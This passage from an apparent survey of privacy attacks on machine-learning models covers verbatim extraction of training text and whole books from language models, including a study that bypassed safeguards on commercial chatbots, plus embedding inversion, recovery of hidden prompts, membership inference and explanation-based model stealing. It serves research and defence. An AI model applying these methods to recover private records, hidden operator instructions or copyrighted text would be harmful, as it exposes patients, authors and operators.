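The strongest evidence that attackers can recover actual training records comes from language models, whose normal output can be a passage of training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. The best-known early study, by Carlini and co-authors in 2021, attacked GPT-2. In 2023, Nasr and co-authors extracted verbatim training text from a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, including one string of just over 4,000 characters.

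The standard measurement takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A stricter look at the same test asks how likely that continuation is:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The product shrinks quickly. Even at 90% per token, the model would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. A high value of p is therefore unusual unless the model has memorised the text.

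Short passages are much weaker evidence of memorization than long ones, because a good model can often guess the next few words of text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from articles written after it. For 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false positive rate based on the newer passages was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

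An extraction method can also make a model appear to have memorized text it never saw. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence, and counts a success if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to get a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2, but it worked just as well for something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model was trained. They conclude that a claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text the model can't have seen.

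Exact matching undercounts extraction because it misses passages that differ by a word or a comma. Counting near matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57% in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

Repeated text is easier to extract because each repetition during training adjusts the parameters towards the same sequence of words. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) extracted more from popular books, which probably appear in the training data in many copies and quotations. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and the only parts of one such book that researchers could extract from it were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Removing duplicates before training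 makes extraction less successful, as *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Whole books

Copyright lawsuits have made books the main test case. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated p for every 50-token continuation, and measured how much of the book lay in passages with p above a given threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work.

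| Model | Harry Potter, p at least 1% | Harry Potter, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on both books. Extracting a random passage from the same collection of books succeeded only about 0.6% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but an average can hide a book that a model has memorised almost completely. Given a few opening words, the same model wrote out the whole Harry Potter novel with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the 200 books were barely memorised by any model.

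Commercial services add refusals and filters, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that these do not always prevent extraction. They tried 13 books on four services in August and September 2025. Their measure counts only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the original order, as a share of the whole book. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

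| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table is not a safety ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model and had to bypass safeguards only for Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. The study did not cover the newer models that the developers have since released.

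*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of three leading models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. These larger figures need more caution because the measure counts matches as short as five words. In one of the paper's two main tests, runs of fewer than ten words made up about three-quarters of the matched text.

### Blind guessing and memorised text

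Domingo-Ferrer doubts that reconstruction is a serious threat in general. He argues that if a record contains H bits of information, finding it by trying every possibility is as hard as guessing a random H-bit cryptographic key, which is infeasible when H is 64 or more.

A gene with three versions contains at most 1.6 bits of information, so an attacker can easily try all three. A table with ten yes-or-no fields has 1,024 possible records, and an attacker could run a membership test on each. But ten fields with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, or about 66 bits, and a photograph or a letter contains far more. An attacker could try only the most likely combinations, but would then miss the unusual records, which are usually more sensitive.

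The argument holds for an attacker who guesses blindly, but someone extracting memorised text draws guesses from the model. If the model produces a passage with probability p, the attacker faces only −log₂ p bits of uncertainty, however much information the passage would contain for someone without the model.

| 50-token passage | Probability p | Bits | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
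| Strongly memorised | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Weakest that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count as extracted | 0.1% | 10 | About 3,000 |
| Likeliest original passage in unseen books | 10⁻²¹ | 70 | About 3 × 10²¹ |

The last row comes from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, who paired four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same writers. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries a second, producing one of these passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Domingo-Ferrer's conclusion therefore holds for text the model hasn't seen, but not for strongly memorised text, which a handful of attempts may be enough to reconstruct.

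Much memorised text lies between these extremes. By the same comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues now use the term "extractable memorisation" only for text whose probability is too high to be explained by ordinary predictability and that someone could obtain with a realistic number of queries.

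Domingo-Ferrer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an attacker who doesn't have the training data can't be sure whether a record is real or a plausible invention. Anyone can check a recovered chapter against a printed copy, but if the hospital's chat assistant produced a letter about a patient's cancer, an outsider would have nothing to compare it with. They could run a membership test on the letter, but such tests make errors.

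The hospital does have the originals, so it can measure the risk itself. It could give the assistant the openings of letters from the fine-tuning data and of similar letters written afterwards, and compare how often the assistant completes each kind correctly. The book results can't replace that test, because a famous novel appears in the training data many times, while fine-tuning may use a patient's letter only a few times.

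## Recovering users' inputs from embeddings and outputs

Protecting a model's training data does not protect the data people later send to the model, because the output depends directly on what they send. When a doctor asks the hospital's chat assistant a question, or the search tool stores a new note, an attacker who obtains the output can try to reconstruct the text. *Input Extraction*, a threat description by the American research organisation RAND, therefore separates this attack from the extraction of training data.

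The person who sent an input usually knows it already, so the attacker is either someone else who obtains the output or a user trying to recover a part of the input that was hidden from them.

| What the attacker holds | Who could hold it | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored embeddings | Someone who steals the database, or the company that hosts it | Usually, queries to the model that made the embeddings |
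| Next-token probabilities | An ordinary user, if the interface returns them; anyone who steals a log of them | A model trained to turn probabilities into prompts |
| Text answers | An ordinary user; anyone who obtains other people's answers | A model trained to turn answers into prompts |
| Hidden states for every token | A cloud host that runs part of the model; someone who steals cached states | The model's weights |

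Another customer of the same service would normally have none of these for someone else's input. To get them, they would need a fault that mixes up customers' databases or caches, or a stolen document such as the explanation reports in Luo and colleagues' attack.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Many organisations treat embeddings as a safe substitute for text. Some send only embeddings to a hosted database and keep the documents themselves. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested that assumption with a method called Vec2Text. Their attacker has an embedding e and can send any text to φ, the model that produced it, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to e:

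x* = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attacker trains two models to do the search:

1. Embed millions of public texts and train an inverter to write each text from its embedding. At 2023 prices, embedding 5 million short documents cost about $35.
2. Give the inverter the stolen embedding to get a first guess.
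3. Embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen embedding.
4. Give a second model, the corrector, both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
5. Repeat the last two steps up to 50 times, keeping the candidates whose embeddings come closest.

In one example, the text to recover was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess got his name and country right but his birth date and town wrong. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

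Most of the success comes from the repeated comparison. In a simplified version that followed one candidate at a time, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts exactly. A corrector without access to the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%.

The attacker can also use the comparison to decide when to stop. If the cosine similarity reaches 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. Domingo-Ferrer's objection that an attacker can't tell a real record from a plausible invention is therefore much weaker here than it is for training data.

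### Recovery rates and text length

The table shows Vec2Text's best results on texts similar to those it trained on. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Embedding model | Average length | Recovered exactly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 83.4 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 55.0 |

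An embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is, so longer texts are harder to recover exactly, though much of their content can still be recovered. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the overlap in individual words between the recovered and original texts was 84% at 81 tokens and about half for unfamiliar news articles of 128 tokens. They did not test longer texts, although many embedding models accept thousands of tokens.

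Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and confirmed that recovery depends heavily on the length of the text. They also recovered some passwords from a leaked list, even though a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small using texts of 60 to 80 characters, and recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. The health-related texts were prompts, not clinical notes, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover.

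These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The same study recovered only 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, the model with the 92% result. The texts came from a different source, but the attack was also much less intensive, with less training, at most five corrections and only one candidate considered at a time. Preparing the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

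### Attacks with less access

Vec2Text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings, plus a query for every guess. Researchers have since reduced both requirements, usually with some loss of accuracy.

One approach, called ALGEN, trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model. The attacker then needs only a few thousand pairs from the victim's model to fit a linear map between the two sets of embeddings. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, need no pairs in advance. A language model proposes possible next words, and the attacker embeds the candidate sentences with a local model. The attacker sends only the most promising ones to the victim's model and uses the replies to fit a map W that minimises

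Σ ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

eᵢ is the local embedding of candidate i, ẽᵢ is the victim model's embedding of it, and λ keeps W from overfitting a handful of examples. The map improves with every word, and the attacker can use it to score the other candidates without more queries.

Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored about 26 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ALGEN scored about 14, and Vec2Text scored about 8 when it had only 1,000 training pairs from an unrelated source. At a score of 26, Zero2Text recovers only fragments of the text, whereas Vec2Text produces near-perfect copies when it has full access.

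*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead describes an inverter that reconstructs the text from the embedding alone. It doesn't query the embedding model to re-embed its guesses during the attack, so the company that runs the model would see no unusual traffic at that stage.

All the reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with neither, who has only a file of vectors from an unknown model, can translate those vectors into the space of a model they do have.

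The vec2vec method relies on different models arranging texts in similar ways. Notes about insulin lie near notes about diabetes in any good embedding space, even though the vectors themselves differ completely between models. The translator learns to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the known model's. Translating a vector there and back must also return roughly the original, and the translation must preserve the similarities between vectors.

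For ordinary text, Jha and colleagues found that 82% to 100% of translated vectors, depending on the pair of models, were closer to the correct vector than to about 8,000 others. They then ran an existing inversion method on translated vectors from 50 company emails. For the best pairs of models, an AI judge found that the output revealed information from 80% of the emails. The outputs were rough paraphrases, such as "upcoming expense statement" for an expense report awaiting approval.

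The attacker needs a large collection of vectors from the unknown model. Translation worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the correct match only 1% of the time.

### The hospital's stored notes

Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes, with fake names in place of the ones removed for privacy. They cut each note to 32 tokens. An inverter trained on Wikipedia recovered 89% of full names and 26% of the shortened notes word for word. Many of the other recovered notes contained only small errors, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". Specific medical terms were harder to recover than common clinical words.

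Real notes are longer, so if the hospital's search tool makes one embedding for a whole note, a thief would probably recover little of the exact wording. But search tools often split documents into passages and embed each one separately, and the shorter the passages, the more of the wording a thief can recover.

A thief can learn a diagnosis from the embedding of a patient record without recovering the record's wording. Jha and colleagues embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the same model used for a set of patient records, then found the ten descriptions closest to each record. For 76% to 100% of records, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was correct. Embedding search is designed to find such matches, and it works equally well for a thief who can query the same embedding model.

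Translated vectors revealed much less. Between models of different families, the same test succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. The translator was also trained on Wikipedia-based text embedded by both models, whereas a thief would have only the hospital's vectors from the unknown model. Keeping the embedding model secret may therefore help, but many organisations use the same few commercial models, and a thief could try each of them.

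If someone steals the embedding store, the hospital should assume that names and diagnoses have leaked. The store needs the same encryption and access rules as the notes.

Morris and colleagues tested noise as a defense against inversion. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the embeddings cut BLEU from 80 to 10 and barely affected search, but noise ten times as strong made search useless. They warned that an attacker might adapt to the noise, and Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an attack that does so in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

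Ordinary Vec2Text fails on noisy embeddings partly because its corrector uses the difference between the embeddings of the target text and the current guess. Both embeddings contain noise, so the variance of the noise in the difference doubles, and as the guess improves, the noise becomes much larger than the real difference. Wang and colleagues therefore train a separate network to remove noise from both embeddings first. They train it on noisy embeddings alone, but must know how strong the noise is. An attacker who can query the noisy service can estimate the strength to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

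On 32-token texts, Vec2Text had a BLEU score of 63 without noise and 19 when trained and tested on noisy embeddings. Removing the noise first raised the score to 49, and the score was still 40 with twice as much noise.

Seputis and colleagues found that rounding the embeddings to 8 bits also reduced recovery while preserving search. But their inverters had not been trained on rounded embeddings, so this defence may also be weaker against an attacker who trains an inverter on them.

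### Recovering a hidden prompt

A chat assistant usually adds text to a user's message before the model sees it, which may include the operator's instructions (the system prompt) and documents the system has looked up. An ordinary user can be the attacker here, trying to recover the added text. If the hospital's assistant adds patient letters to the prompt, those letters are at risk as well as the instructions.

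The probabilities for the next token reveal much more about the prompt than the chosen token does. Suppose the hidden part of a prompt contains a letter that mentions warfarin, and the user asks for general advice. The model may begin its answer with the same word as usual, but give "bleeding" a probability of 0.5% instead of 0.01%. Thousands of small shifts like this form a pattern that depends on the prompt. The attacker runs a model on many known prompts, records the probabilities and trains an inverter to reconstruct the prompt from them.

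*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes an inverter by Morris and co-authors that recovers prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. Nazir and co-authors later used the probabilities for several tokens in a row and recovered more prompts exactly. They first compressed each list of probabilities to the size of an embedding. This should lose little information, because a model calculates all the probabilities from a much shorter hidden state. Carlini and colleagues used the same property to expose the last layer in their extraction attack. Most users of commercial services see only a few of the probabilities or none.

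Text answers are available to everyone but reveal less. Methods that infer the prompt from them reconstruct it only approximately, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 4.77% in BLEU over earlier methods across nine datasets of user and system prompts, and finds that common defences gave limited protection. An approximate copy may be enough for a competitor to imitate an operator's instructions, but it is much less useful for learning a patient's name or exact dose.

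To recover another user's prompt this way, an attacker needs the answers the model gave that user. A reseller that relays the conversation already has the prompt, so the attack matters mainly when answers leak without their prompts, for instance in a folder of AI-written summaries.

### Different prompts, different internal states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard language model almost certainly gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The proof has three main steps:

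1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model consists of smooth operations, this function is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them.
2. It isn't zero for all parameters, because the researchers can construct a model that separates the two prompts. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of making them collide.
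3. Training by gradient descent can't move the parameters from ordinary settings onto that thin set, except with probability zero.

The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no collisions.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, which is possible because the hidden state at each position depends only on the current token and those before it. The attacker tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed first state, then keeps that token and moves to the second. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

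To use SIPIT, an attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states for every token at some layer. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. A cloud host that runs the whole model already receives the prompt as text, so it gains nothing from SIPIT. The attack is a threat when a host runs only some of the layers or a thief obtains cached states. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties as someone handling the text itself.

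The word "invertible" in the title applies to these states, and only when the input is a real sequence of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if an attacker can construct arbitrary inputs to match a model's outputs, the reconstructed input need not resemble the original.

Final text answers are not invertible even in the narrower sense. To write each token, the model reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to a single choice. A one-token answer can take at most 50,000 values, so many prompts must produce the same answer. Longer answers narrow the possibilities, especially when they repeat details from the question. But if the hospital's assistant replies only that a dose is safe, the question could have been about many different drugs and patients.

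## How the threat models differ and how the attacks combine

A model that resists one of these attacks can still be vulnerable to the others, because they target different secrets and require different things of the attacker. In the table, extraction includes distillation.

| | Model extraction | Membership inference | Inversion of training data | Inversion of users' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
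| Secret targeted | The model's parameters or abilities | Whether a known record was in the training data | A hidden field, a typical class member or an actual record | Text, images or values that someone submitted |
| Who is harmed | The model's owner | The person the record describes | People in the training data, authors of memorised text, sometimes people outside the data | The sender, or whoever the input describes |
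| Access needed | Answers; scores, logits or explanations make it cheaper | Usually scores; sometimes labels are enough | Text for language models; scores, labels or weights for classifiers | Someone else's embedding, hidden states, answer or explanation |
| Auxiliary knowledge | Suitable inputs; the architecture, for most exact attacks | All or most of the record, and usually similar data | Anything from a class name to most of the record | Usually similar data and access to the model that produced the output |
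| Queries | Dozens for a linear model, up to millions for a large one | Often one per record | A handful for strongly memorised text, thousands or more otherwise | Up to millions to prepare, then few or none per input |
| Offline work | Solving equations or training a substitute | Training up to hundreds of reference models | Little for text; training an image generator for faces | Training an inverter |
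| Measure of success | Accuracy, fidelity or functional equivalence | True positive rate at a very low false positive rate | Gain over guessing without the model; matches with real records | Exact recovery or overlap with the original |
| Visibility to the operator | High volume, unless spread over many accounts | Very low | Low to moderate, depending on the number of attempts | Low; the theft may leave no trace in the query logs |
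| If the owner publishes the weights | Nothing is left to extract | Worse: unlimited, unmonitored queries | Worse, for the same reason | Reveals no input, but makes stolen embeddings or hidden states easier to invert |

Publishing a model's weights therefore makes extraction unnecessary and the training data harder to protect. *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a classifier's weights can be released without exposing its training data, and describes a method for recovering close likenesses of the training examples from the weights. Selling a model carries a similar risk. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank whose shared model reveals what proportion of its borrowers default. The bank could lose depositors' trust even if no individual borrower's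 record leaked.

### What "black box" leaves out

Oksuz and colleagues propose describing an attacker in six parts instead of one. Suppose the hospital group adds a model that predicts stroke risk from age, blood pressure and other measurements, and provides an explanation of each prediction. Both attackers in the table would normally count as black-box, since neither sees the model's parameters.

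| Part of the threat model | A rival copying the model | Someone holding a stolen report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and protected asset | A working copy of the model | One patient's measurements |
| Knowledge of the model | None | None |
| Prediction output | A label | A risk score |
| Source of explanations | None | The patient's report |
| Auxiliary data | Invented patients | Records of similar patients |
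| Query budget and adaptivity | 100,000, each chosen in light of earlier answers | A few thousand beforehand, none about the victim |

An attacker can sometimes work out the patient's data from the stolen report alone. A common type of explanation, the Shapley value, divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. In a simple linear model, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If each year of age adds 0.5 points of risk, the average age is 50 and the report attributes 10 points to age, the patient is 70. Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, showed that recovery is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. Commercial services generally return approximations, so attacks on them can only estimate the patient's data.

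Oksuz and colleagues also want threat models to list the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. In the stroke example, a doctor calls the model, the report describes a patient, and the adversary is whoever obtains the report. Limiting the adversary's queries would do little, because the query about the patient came from the doctor's account. When a rival copies the model by querying it with invented patients, the caller is the adversary and there is no data subject.

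### Explanations as a source of information

Attackers in the 25 studies obtained explanations in five ways:

| Route | How the attacker gets the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | The service returns it with the answer | Using suggested changes to a loan application to copy the model |
| Derived by the attacker | The attacker builds it from predictions, often through a substitute model | Zhao and co-authors improved image reconstruction against a model that offered no explanations |
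| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals another person's report | The stroke report, or the attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial services |
| Privileged access | The attacker sees quantities available only during training or debugging | Cohen and co-authors inferred membership from each record's influence on the model |
| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simplified model that explains the original | Naretto and co-authors found that such a model can leak more about membership than the original |

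Switching off the explanation feature would stop only the first of these routes.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it contains. A single gradient reveals every weight of a linear model, as the opening section showed. For a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, Milli and colleagues proved, under certain independence assumptions, that the number of gradient queries needed grows only in proportion to h log h. With labels, the number must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of input features, so gradients save the most queries when inputs have many features, as images do.

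A counterfactual explanation shows a nearby input that would have received a different answer. The secret model used earlier to illustrate extraction answers "positive" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. Finding its boundary from labels took more than 20 queries, but one query is enough if the service returns the nearest point on the boundary instead. For the query (1, 0), that point is (0, 0.5). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the step from the query to the counterfactual, (−1, 0.5), is parallel to the weight vector. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 : −1, and because the boundary passes through (0, 0.5), the bias on the same scale is 0.5.

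Extraction is less straightforward with real models and explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that a counterfactual attack by Aïvodji and co-authors produced a copy that agreed with an income-prediction model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Khouna and co-authors recovered whole decision trees and random forests exactly, but their attack needed counterfactuals as close as possible to the original input.

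Explanations help membership inference less consistently. One attack measures the distance from a record to its counterfactual, much as label-only attacks measure the distance to the decision boundary. Its best reported result on a credit dataset was an AUC of 0.679, with a true positive rate of 5.13% at a false positive rate of 1%. On several other combinations of data and method, it barely beat chance.

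Some of the more impressive results don't isolate the effect of the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with the same attacker minus the explanation:

contribution of the explanation = success with it − success without it

A test of whether explanations help an attacker should keep everything else the same, including the query budget. An attack on image models that combined explanations with repeated queries had an AUC of at least 0.915, but a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks. Queries are also hard to count, because the service may run its model many times to produce one explanation. Nearly all this evidence comes from images and tables, so we can conclude little from it about explanations from language models.

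### Four attacks on the same models

Comparing results across papers is hard because researchers attack different models. Liu, Wen and colleagues (*ML-Doctor*, 2021) avoided this by running membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model stealing (their term for extraction) on the same 20 image classifiers. They trained five network designs on each of four datasets: Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing images), UTKFace and CelebA (faces), and STL10 (animals and vehicles). They resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and split each dataset into four equal parts, so that the attacker's data came from the same source as the target's but did not overlap with it. They ran every experiment ten times.

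The table gives average results for the simplest network. The gap is the difference between its accuracy on training images and on new ones.

| Dataset | Gap, in points | Membership inference accuracy | Agreement of stolen copy | Model inversion accuracy | Attribute inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 | 55.9% | 93.2% | 58.6% | – |
| UTKFace | 18.2 | 62.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 79.2% |
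| CelebA | 29.3 | 64.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 76.4% |
| STL10 | 48.3 | 77.4% | 66.3% | 35.3% | – |

The membership and stealing attacks in the table were black-box, while the other two used the model's weights. Inversion accuracy is the share of reconstructed images that a separate classifier recognised as the intended class.

As the datasets became more complex, membership inference became easier and model stealing became harder. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two attacks' success was −0.821, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which strengthens the signal that membership tests use but also makes a model's outputs depend heavily on the particular images it memorised. The attacker doesn't have those images, so a copy trained on other images learns a different decision boundary.

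The correlation across the twenty models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were trained on only four datasets and much of the correlation reflects differences between those datasets. A better test is to keep the dataset fixed and vary the amount of training. On UTKFace and CelebA, membership inference worked better after 100 passes through the data than after 10, and model stealing worked less well, which supports the overfitting explanation. Like stealing, inversion generally worked better on less overfitted models, except on Fashion-MNIST, possibly because the image generator was better at faces than at clothes. Attribute inference showed no clear relationship with overfitting.

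All 20 models had reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they were more overfitted than a carefully trained model should be. Overfitting also affects how much an attacker gains from seeing the weights. On CelebA, white-box access raised membership inference accuracy against the simplest network from 64.5% to 72.1%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, stopped training their models earlier and found no significant advantage for white-box attacks. The main danger of publishing such a model's weights may be that attackers can then query it without limit.

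The correlation can't be assumed to hold for language models. Their general training uses so much text, much of it only once, that the average gap is small. By the ML-Doctor reasoning, they should be hard targets for membership inference and easy ones for copying, and the evidence in earlier sections roughly fits. But distillation copies a skill rather than matching labels, so the resemblance may be partly accidental. A model that is easy to distil can also reproduce a novel it has memorised. Fine-tuning a model several times over on a few thousand hospital letters is closer to the conditions in ML-Doctor. Even there, a high membership risk doesn't show that a model is protected against copying unless the model is tested.

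### Attacking a stolen copy

An attacker who has copied a model has the copy's weights and can query it without limit, leaving no trace on the original service. In the clearest demonstration, from 2016, the researchers who copied models on Amazon and BigML also attacked a face recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing one face by querying the model directly took about 20,600 queries, so all 40 would have taken around 800,000. Instead, they copied the model with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, and ran white-box inversion on the copy. The resulting faces looked the same as those obtained from the original model's weights. For a single face, though, copying the model first would have doubled the number of queries.

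Extracting a kernel logistic regression model also reconstructs some of its training data, because the model stores some training examples among its parameters and compares each new input with them. When the same researchers solved for the parameters of a small digit classifier of this type, they recovered recognisable versions of the 20 handwritten digits it had stored. No commercial prediction service offered such models at the time.

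There is less evidence that a copy is useful for membership tests. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that extracted models can leak personal data through both membership inference and inversion. But whether a copy preserves the membership signal depends on how the attacker made it. If the attacker solved for the parameters almost exactly, the copy will show the same unusual confidence about a training record as the original. A substitute trained on other people's X-rays may give the right labels without reproducing that extra confidence. The ML-Doctor results suggest a further obstacle, since the models that leaked most about membership were the hardest to copy.

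An attacker often has little reason to copy a model before running membership tests. A test may need only one query per person, so copying the model first would usually take more queries. Copying first makes sense for an attacker who wants to test a very large number of people, or who doesn't want the operator to see whose records they are testing.

### From membership tests to missing data

A membership test can also help fill in a missing field. Suppose the attacker knows that a patient was in the training data and has the patient's record except for whether they smoke. The attacker completes the record both ways, tests each version for membership and keeps the one with the higher score. For a field with m possible values, this takes m tests.

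Yeom and colleagues formalised this chain and measured its success as

attribute advantage = accuracy on training records − accuracy on other records

For the warfarin attack described earlier, this was the gap of about 4 percentage points. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), a review of formal privacy definitions, shows by reduction that a successful membership attack can be used to build an attribute attack, and vice versa.

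These reductions let an attacker fill in a missing field only if the membership test can distinguish two almost identical records. A model that is confident about a patient's record may be just as confident about the same record with one answer changed. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) proves that an attack can succeed at ordinary membership inference and still have no advantage over guessing when it must tell such records apart. The chain is therefore sound in theory, but an attacker can't count on it working against a particular model.

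If the attacker knows none of the fields, the same approach would mean testing every plausible record. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved when this works. For a training set of n records and a chosen failure rate δ, their attacker has a list of n²/δ candidates that includes all the training records, and tests each one. The test's false positive rate must be about δ²/n², which makes the expected number of false alarms

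(n²/δ) × (δ²/n²) = δ

With 1,000 training records and δ at 1%, the list has 100 million candidates and the test may wrongly flag about one non-member in 10 billion. If it also finds 10% of members, the attacker recovers about 100 real records and probably no false positives. The strictest LiRA test described earlier had a target false-positive rate of one in 100,000, which would produce about 1,000 false positives on this list.

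Getting a list of possible records is an even bigger obstacle than the error rate. In the proof, the attacker designs the distribution that the training data come from, and so knows every possible record in advance. Levi and Dagan extend the result to exponentially many possible records by sorting them into a manageable number of categories and producing one candidate for each, but the attacker still designs the distribution. The proof shows that reconstruction can follow from membership inference, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the hospital's X-rays this way.

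*Let the Privacy Games Begin!* shows that resistance to membership inference doesn't imply resistance to reconstruction, at least under the usual definitions. Those definitions give the reconstruction attacker more knowledge and test membership on average records rather than the worst case. Resistance to membership inference doesn't imply resistance to property inference either.

### Combining weaker signals

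Liu, Li and colleagues measured how much one attack improves another on three network designs and three image datasets. They left out model stealing because their definition of a combination excludes turning a black-box model into a white-box one.

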